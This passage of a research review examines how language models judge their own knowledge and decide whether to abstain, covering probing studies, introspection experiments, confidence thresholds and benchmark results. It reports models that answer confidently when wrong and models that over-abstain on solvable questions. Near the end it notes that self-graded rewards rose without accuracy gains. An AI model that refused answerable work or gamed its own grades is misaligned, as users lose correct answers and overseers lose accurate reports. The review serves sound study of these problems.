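A signal of this sort has no effect on abstention unless something connects it to refusal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Before the models wrote any answer, their internal activity showed whether an entity was familiar. This correlated with how reliable their answers were, but the models did not refuse accordingly. In Gemma, chat training seems to have connected the signal to refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions in the version of the model trained only to predict text, and the same directions controlled refusal in the chat version.

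### Predicting a model's errors from another model's states

If a judgement draws on something private to the model, it should be better than one that draws on another model's reading of the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal states. They used three models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe read a model's internal state at the end of a question and predicted whether a target model would answer correctly. A *self-probe* read the target's own state, while an *external probe* read the state of another model given the same question.

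Three of the datasets tested factual knowledge (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). On the full test sets, self-probes had little or no advantage over external probes, which matched them in mathematics for all three models and on factual questions for two of the three.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was obscuring a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would answer correctly would therefore be right about Llama on roughly 80% of factual questions, even with no information specific to Llama.

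They therefore kept the trained probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions in this set, self-probes did better than external probes for every combination of model and dataset. In a further analysis, Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen-3-32B, a larger model that also made the external probes stronger. The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best external probe's, averaged over layers, for one factual and one mathematical dataset.

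| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

All four advantages on TriviaQA disagreements are statistically significant but small. Ashuach and colleagues report that each closes between 3.4% and 6.8% of the gap between the best external probe and a perfect score. Together with the absolute advantages, these percentages imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing. The models seem to have some private information about whether they will be right, but far too little to decide which of these questions to answer.

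Testing on questions where only one model succeeds also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned to detect Gemma's success as a stand-in for Llama's, it will be wrong on all of these questions. The self-probe's advantage is still evidence that the models' states contain model-specific information, because without it the two probes would do equally well. But that advantage overstates how much a developer would gain by using the model's own state on ordinary questions. Results on the full test sets give a better estimate of that gain.

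The factual advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliable from about the tenth to fifteenth layer. Ashuach and colleagues think this advantage reflects each model's own success or failure at retrieving facts from memory. They found no consistent advantage in mathematics at any depth, perhaps because a problem's structure makes it hard for every model. In mathematics, a judge that reads another model's state can apparently do as well as one that reads the model's own.

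Much of the public information is about which names and topics a question mentions. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to a list of its named entities and nouns, gave this list to the target model and trained probes on the result. These probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and about half on Mintaka. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they did no better than guessing. The probes for factual questions may therefore depend heavily on familiarity, which has the weaknesses already described.

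These scores do not distinguish soundness from completeness, because two probes with the same AUROC could make opposite kinds of error. Ashuach and colleagues also judged correctness by a single answer to a single wording, which is a looser standard than the working definition of knowledge.

### Errors that a classifier finds and the model does not report

Probes can do much better once the model has written its answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four models from the Mistral and Llama families on ten datasets and found that the signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

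The researchers compared this probe with the model's own report, using a method from Kadavath and colleagues. The method is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model gives to "True". The table shows AUROC scores for two chat models on trivia, sentences that test for gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, own report | Mistral 7B, probe | Llama 3 8B, own report | Llama 3 8B, probe |
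|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Winobias | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Math | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Mistral's own reports on the last two datasets were slightly worse than guessing, although its internal state contained enough information to catch most of the errors. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on examples labelled right or wrong, while the models had no such training for their reports. It still shows that a model's words can be a poor summary of its internal state. This matters for abstention mainly because it affects soundness, since a system that used the probe could withhold many false answers that the model itself would endorse.

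The probe transfers poorly, as other fitted judgements do. When Orgad and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat a simple method that uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

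It is also weaker on the errors that matter most, those the model makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the internal state. For the two chat models, the probes scored 0.84 and 0.89 at recognising questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.67 and 0.64 for those that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time. This agrees with the finding of Yax and colleagues that fitted judgements on unfamiliar questions follow consistency more than accuracy.

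In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. For some groups of questions that Mistral usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the model's ordinary answers. Orgad and colleagues infer that a model can encode which answer is right and still produce a wrong one. In the working sense, a model that rarely gives the right answer does not know it, so these cases do not violate positive introspection. They bear on neither soundness nor completeness, but they suggest that better ways of choosing an answer could increase what a model knows.

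These results also do not establish that the probe relies on information available only to the model being probed. Orgad and colleagues did not train probes on a second model that had read the same question and answer, and such probes might detect many of the same errors.

### The dispute over privileged access

Other researchers have tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can predict it. If it can, it has what philosophers call *privileged access* to itself. In *Looking Inward*, an early study, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) concluded that it can. They asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be, and did not let them reason in writing first. Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

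Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o's behaviour was predicted correctly 49.4% of the time by GPT-4o itself and 36.6% of the time by Llama. More training examples did not close the gap.

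A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not on any predictions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Developers often update models, so they would want a model's judgement of its own knowledge to adjust in the same way.

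The advantage disappeared on other tasks. Trained models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or how long a response would be. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% to 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, internally computing what it would say and then working out the property in question, which would explain why long responses are too hard. They point out that predicting whether an answer will be *correct* is different, because correctness depends on a fact about the world that the model cannot directly access. Through simulation, a model could predict its answer and perhaps how strongly it favours that answer. Like other measures of consistency, simulation would therefore help more with completeness than with soundness,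 though the experiments measured neither.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report privileged access in newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, without training them to predict themselves. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks:

- predicting one of the first ten words of one's own response;
- predicting what one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it;
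- identifying which of several paraphrased questions led to a given response;
- guessing a secret word from clues that the same model wrote.

Models generally predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models predicted it on average (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2 could also predict, without reasoning in writing, which choice its written reasoning would lead to on a dilemma, and these predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues chose tasks with no known right answer so that models could not succeed by remembering one. Because there was no answer for the model to know, the results bear on neither soundness nor completeness.

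Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself well merely because it resembles itself. Other models that resemble it closely might do equally well. They tested this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. For pairs of sentences of which one was grammatical, they measured a model's preference in two ways:

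- **Direct:** the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).
- **Prompted:** how strongly the model favours the first sentence when asked which is better English.

If a model's prompted preferences draw on its own knowledge, they should match its direct preferences more closely than they match those of a near-identical model. Song and colleagues found no such effect. More similar models agreed more, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. The results were the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text.

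Most of the models were accurate by both methods, but even within a single model the two sets of grammatical preferences correlated weakly, never above 0.25. A model can thus perform a task well and answer questions about it well while using different information for each. The same-basis condition therefore fails in grammar. This result does not directly test soundness or completeness, because the models judged sentences rather than their own knowledge.

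The objection about similarity applies well to Binder and colleagues' comparison of Llama with GPT-4o, which are very different models, and Introspect-Bench does not control for similarity either. The experiment with changed behaviour seems harder to explain by similarity, since the old and new versions of GPT-4o were near copies and the predictions still fitted the new one better. Even so, the extra training may have shifted the model's answers and its predictions in the same direction without the model using any information about itself. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might give a different result, and they tested no model that had learned to predict itself.

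Lindsey takes a middle position, holding that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have privileged access to the concepts they have learned. On this view, that advantage does not show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

### Noticing a change in one's own state

Lindsey sets a higher standard for introspection. A model's description of its state must be accurate, must depend causally on that state, and must not be inferred from the model's own output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, not directly from the state itself. The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it.

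In the main experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, Lindsey adds a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal state. He then asks the model whether it detects an injected "thought". When the injection had a suitable strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Lindsey stresses that this ability is highly unreliable.

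Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the model may be detecting only that something is odd. They could not run the experiment on Claude Opus 4.1, so they used open models. They also added a condition in which they injected nothing into the model's internal state but used the prompt to push it towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which had detected real injections well, often reported an injection in this condition too. When it could choose between an altered prompt, an altered internal state and no change, it performed close to chance. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

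Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels derived from their own internal states. In one, the label measured how strongly a model favoured its stored belief over a contrary claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted the label correctly 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the names involved, before the network had processed them in context, was right 57% of the time. Predicting a label that comes from an internal state therefore does not require access to that state.

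In another experiment, they shuffled the labels before deriving a direction from them to remove such shortcuts, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped. The models' accuracy then fell close to that of always guessing the most common label. This is weaker evidence against introspection than the simple classifier's success is against the original interpretation, because a model might have some access to its internal state and still be unable to pick out an arbitrary direction from a few examples.

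Singh and colleagues hold that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every computation in a language model uses its internal states, including a judgement that a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a second process that examines such a computation and can fail separately from it, so a model can give the right answer and still wrongly doubt it. Positive introspection rules out this failure when the model reliably gives that answer. Their experiments provide no evidence about soundness or completeness, however, because the models were not judging whether they knew an answer.

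For abstention, a developer can set a weaker standard than Singh and colleagues do. The model's verdict must change when its answer stops being reliable, but it need not come from a distinct second process. Their controls also help test this weaker standard. If a classifier that sees only the question predicts the model's errors as well as the model's own verdict does, the verdict has not been shown to benefit from access to the model's internal state. The verdict may also become outdated when further training changes what the model knows, because the questions will look the same.

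## From the judgement to the decision to abstain

An accurate judgement of what a model knows prevents errors only if the system acts on it. Under the rules considered so far, the system gives the answer p only if Kp, or only if KKp. A common alternative bases the decision on the probability that the answer is correct. This rule does not need positive introspection, but it works badly if the model's confidence is far from its accuracy.

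### Answering above a confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability c of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

c − (1 − c)λ.

This is positive when c > λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants the cut-off to fall at some threshold t can therefore set the penalty at λ = t/(1 − t). The expected score then simplifies to

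(c − t)/(1 − t),

so answering is better than abstaining exactly when c exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% likely to be correct | Expected score if 95% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model never lowers its score by guessing instead of abstaining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) observe in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention, and that this reinforces overconfidence during training.

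In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose that tests state the threshold in the prompt. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, so they suggest using a few standard thresholds. A model that abstained exactly when its chance of being correct fell below the stated threshold would do best at every threshold. They call this *behavioural calibration* and leave open whether existing models have it.

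The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that Chow's model gives each error and each rejection a cost, and that the best system rejects an input when the expected cost of classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 1 − t, the system should classify only when its chance of being correct is at least t. This is the same rule, because subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying by 1 − t turns the points for a correct answer, an abstention and an error into costs of 0, 1 − t and 1.

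Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how often it rejects inputs at each threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes a system reject 10 more inputs. If its probabilities are accurate, about 2 of those 10 would have been errors. A developer can then estimate the error rate without knowing the correct answers.

### Why the rule needs calibration and not introspection

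To apply the threshold rule, a program only has to compare c with t. The model does not have to know that its confidence exceeds the threshold.

A model may be uncertain about its own chance of being correct. Suppose this chance is equally likely to be 60% or 90%, so that the overall chance is 75%. The expected score is linear in c, so it is the same as if the chance were known to be exactly 75%. The second-order rule is stricter, because it makes the model abstain if there is even one accessible world in which the model does not know the answer.

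Small misjudgements near the threshold also lower the expected score only slightly. With a threshold of 75%, giving an answer that is 74% likely to be correct loses 0.04 points on average. Williamson's margins for error are therefore much less of a problem here, because a model that cannot tell 74% from 76% loses little by answering in both cases or in neither.

Large errors in confidence can make a system answer when it should abstain. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, a system with a 75% threshold will give all of them and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. This happens even if 90% is an accurate report of the model's internal confidence. Consistent errors are similarly dangerous because a model can be as confident in them as in its correct answers.

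Good calibration on average may not be enough either. A model could be overconfident about law and underconfident about medicine, and the two errors could cancel out in the average. Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are accurate. When the estimates contain errors, separate thresholds for different classes can work better than a single one. The confidence scores also have to vary, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence would have to answer every question or abstain on all of them.

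### Whether models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. It measured GPT-4o's confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions. It then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

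| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 637 | 363 | – |
| With the option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than did the question's difficulty, topic and wording, or how easily a search found relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The option to abstain removed 229 errors but also 337 correct answers, so it improves the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60%.

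To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues edited the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. They found the average difference between its state on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference as the model read new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without editing, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The added vector was at most 6% as long as the internal state, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' vector was about twice as long as the state it altered. The smaller edit makes Kumaran and colleagues' experiment better evidence about the model's normal behaviour.

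But the experiment does not fully separate confidence from a tendency to abstain. The researchers chose the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to abstain, so the added vector may partly represent a preference for abstaining. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the answers accounts for 67% of the effect. This result has the same weakness, because a model that gives less probability to abstaining will choose it less often.

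The signal was also only moderately good at picking out errors. Between the two extremes, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that about half of the additional answers were correct.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, and its original confidence still strongly predicted whether it abstained. But it was over-cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. The original instruction hardly affected Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows what it can do with a favourable prompt.

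### Models that ignore the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. They also asked the models to state their confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions).

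The models answered almost everything at every penalty, even though with a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. Their stated confidence hardly changed across penalties, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Both results can be right, because the experiments test different steps. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to answer the questions it is more confident about, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty for errors rises. A model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 60% would pass the first test and fail the second, since it would abstain on the same questions whether the penalty was 1 point or 9.

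The instructions also differed. When Kumaran's team varied the threshold, they gave it as a percentage. Wang's team gave only the penalty, λ, so the model had to work out the threshold, λ/(1 + λ), itself. Models may be able to follow a stated threshold but unable to work one out from a penalty, or they may work it out only when asked. A developer could test this by giving the same model both kinds of instruction.

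The two teams also measured confidence differently. Kumaran's team used the probabilities of the options, and Wang's team used the model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions may fit its internal probabilities better than its stated confidence. This would agree with the gap that Orgad and colleagues found between models' internal states and what the models report. The teams also used different models and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

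Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids verbal reports by having models play a game. A model sees how often a teammate has answered earlier questions correctly. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. If the teammate is right with probability a, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right exceeds the threshold a.

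Many recent models tended to keep the questions they could answer. But after Ackerman controlled for surface features such as topic and length, the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier correctness never exceeded 0.3. Correctness is a noisy measure of confidence, so he also used the spread of probability across the answer options. The correlation between decisions and this spread reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

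Surface cues often predicted decisions at least as well, and some were misleading. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models were usually biased towards answering, and some models underused even a perfect teammate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on SimpleQA. These models are now at least a year old, and the newer ones in the study generally did better.

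### Applying the threshold from outside

A developer can apply the rule outside the model. Wang and colleagues had a program use each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score when a program applies the threshold |
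|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The program helped every model, but none scored above 0, the score for declining every question. The models' confidence estimates were poor on this exam, although Wang and colleagues present the problem mainly as a failure to use good estimates. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. Qwen3-Next was the most confident and, with the threshold applied, had the lowest score in the table.

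In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) got better results on easier questions. He prompted each model to list the information it needed, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating was at least 0.90. He tested 11 models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 8.9% with his method, and the models still answered 87.6%.

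Per model, this means about 34 fewer wrong answers and 68 fewer correct ones, so the method is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2 points. Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions as "lost value". That share is not a fault in a system that aims for 90% reliability, because an answer that is 69% likely to be correct has an expected score of −2.1 at that threshold. With a high threshold, most of the withheld answers may be correct.

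### Reasoning training and the options in the prompt

Abstention also depends on things that have little to do with confidence. *AbstentionBench* compared 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer directly, for example because they are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally register that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. One possible cause is that reasoning training usually rewards correct final answers without penalising wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.

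Both studies date from mid-2025 and concern flawed questions more than gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that has learned to spot a false premise may still not recognise when it never learned a fact.

Models can also abstain too much. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether conclusions in logic problems were true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The same change had little effect on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions.

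Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model generated the explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Apparently, an extra option with any name was enough to prompt abstention.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the models the questions on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the models had been declining problems they could solve, which is only partly right. A model that knew just 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 66%. Abstaining on questions with a 66% chance of success is also sensible if an error loses more than about twice what a correct answer gains, and the prompts did not state a penalty.

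A further difficulty with logic problems is that "Unknown" can mean that the premises do not settle whether the conclusion is true. This would help to explain why the models, when asked, attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question rather than to their own inability. Every question had a definite answer, so these explanations were wrong, and some of the responses may have been errors of logic rather than decisions to abstain. In 40.6% of the cases, however, a separate classifier found that the model's written reasoning had reached the correct answer before it chose "Unknown", so its final choice did not follow from its reasoning.

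### How current models score

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so a wrong answer counts as −1 and an abstention as 0. This corresponds to a threshold of 50%, since answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

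Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. In a later ranking on the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* put GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67.

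Fable 5.2 leads largely because of how much it knows. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its score implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. So it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The rate means little without accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

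Which model is best depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so that it answers 2% of all questions wrongly. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable 5.2 would score 67 and this more cautious model would score 48. With a penalty of 9 points, if neither model changed its answers, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and the cautious model would score 32. Fable 5.2 might well abstain more if it were told that the penalty was 9, but the published scores do not show whether it would. The scores are also not enough to fill in the four-cell table of known and unknown answers, because they do not show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

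### Whether a self-assessment should overrule an answer

The threshold rule assumes that a system has one confidence estimate. A system may instead contain a process that favours an answer and a separate self-assessment that rejects it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues against a rule he calls the *veto*, under which the self-assessment automatically wins. The veto resembles the rule that a system should answer only if KKp, because both require a second-order judgement to approve the answer.

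In his main example, an agent examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator finds no particular mistake but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while believing that one is not justified in believing it.

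Agolli begins with the strongest argument for deferring to the warning, which he adapts from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. An agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either keep every conclusion that receives a warning or give them all up. Suppose 1,000 conclusions receive warnings, 900 of them based on bad reasoning and 100 on good. Keeping a well-reasoned conclusion earns 1 point and keeping a badly reasoned one loses 1. Giving them all up scores 0, and keeping them all scores −800. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people cannot normally do better, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

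A machine might do better. Agolli supposes that the process that keeps or drops conclusions uses an internal signal that the self-assessment cannot read. The signal accompanies 95 of the 100 well-founded conclusions but only 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

The self-assessment has its own information, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning. The 1,000 cases divide as follows:

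| Internal signal | Result of the check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | favourable | 38 | 1 | keeps | approves |
| present | unfavourable | 57 | 44 | keeps | rejects |
| absent | favourable | 2 | 19 | drops | approves |
| absent | unfavourable | 3 | 836 | drops | rejects |

The self-assessment is based only on the result of the check. The check is favourable for 60 conclusions, of which 40 are well-founded, so the self-assessment approves all 60. The check is unfavourable for the other 940, of which only 60 are well-founded, so the self-assessment rejects them all. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, because 40 of those it approves are well-founded and 880 of those it rejects are ill-founded.

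The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. It removes 57 well-founded conclusions and 44 ill-founded ones, which lowers the score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall but wrong in 56% of these cases, which are unusual because the agent's signal is present in all of them.

This result depends heavily on the penalty. Agolli acknowledges that he gives errors and successes equal weight. The next table uses the same decisions and verdicts but applies a larger penalty to ill-founded conclusions.

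| Policy | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep conclusions when the signal is present | 50 | 5 | −40 | −310 |
| The same, with the veto | 37 | 36 | 35 | 29 |

The veto does better once the penalty for an error exceeds 57/44, or about 1.3 points. This corresponds to a threshold of 56%, the share of disputed conclusions that are well-founded. The example therefore supports the veto for a developer who wants answers to be at least 75% reliable. A developer should judge a veto by its results in the disputed cases, since overall accuracy can be misleading. Agolli similarly says that a self-assessment should be able to force withdrawal only if there is evidence that this helps.

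He also points out that the system could check a conclusion before deciding whether to report it. Suppose each check deducts 0.2 points and the system reports only the conclusions it finds to be well-founded. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, while checking them first would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower their score from 37 to 30.2. The self-assessment is therefore useful for deciding which conclusions to check, even when it isn't a good enough reason to withdraw them. A language model could do this by searching for a source before it answers a disputed question.

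Agolli admits that no study has shown any current system to work like his agent. The experiments he cites, including those of Orgad and colleagues, concern whether answers are *correct*, while his argument concerns whether the reasoning behind them is *sound*, and bad reasoning sometimes reaches a true conclusion. No one has shown, either, that a signal of sound reasoning still guides a model's answers after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment.

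The gap between correctness and soundness matters less for abstention, since users mostly need correct answers. More importantly, he also concedes that a self-assessment may have more authority over what an agent says and does than over what it believes. A system could therefore keep a disputed conclusion for its own further work but decline to give it to a user.

### Agreement that makes a system worse

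Developers might try to avoid such disputes by rewarding a model when its answers and self-assessments agree. Agolli warns that this can make either the answers or the self-assessments worse. The model can learn to drop every answer its self-assessment rejects, including good ones. It can also learn to approve every answer it keeps, which he calls an *echo*. Like a model that always claims to know, an echo would satisfy positive introspection without catching any errors.

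The amount of disagreement between an agent's self-assessment and the conclusions it keeps does not show which of the two needs to change. Agolli compares two agents that each receive 1,000 warnings, 100 of them about well-founded conclusions. Each agent keeps 140 of the conclusions, although its self-assessment rejects all 1,000.

| | Agent with a good signal | Agent with a poor signal |
|---|---|---|
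| Well-founded conclusions kept | 95 | 45 |
| Ill-founded conclusions kept | 45 | 95 |
| Score | 50 | −50 |
| Score with the veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments after an echo | 950 | 850 |

Someone who saw only the answers and the verdicts could not tell these agents apart. But the veto harms the agent with the good signal and helps the other, and an echo does the reverse. To choose between the veto and the echo, a developer needs to know which conclusions are well-founded.

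No study that Agolli cites trained a model for exactly this kind of agreement, but several found related problems. Models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they fixed wrong ones. When a model's own grades determined its reward during training, the grades rose without a matching improvement in accuracy.
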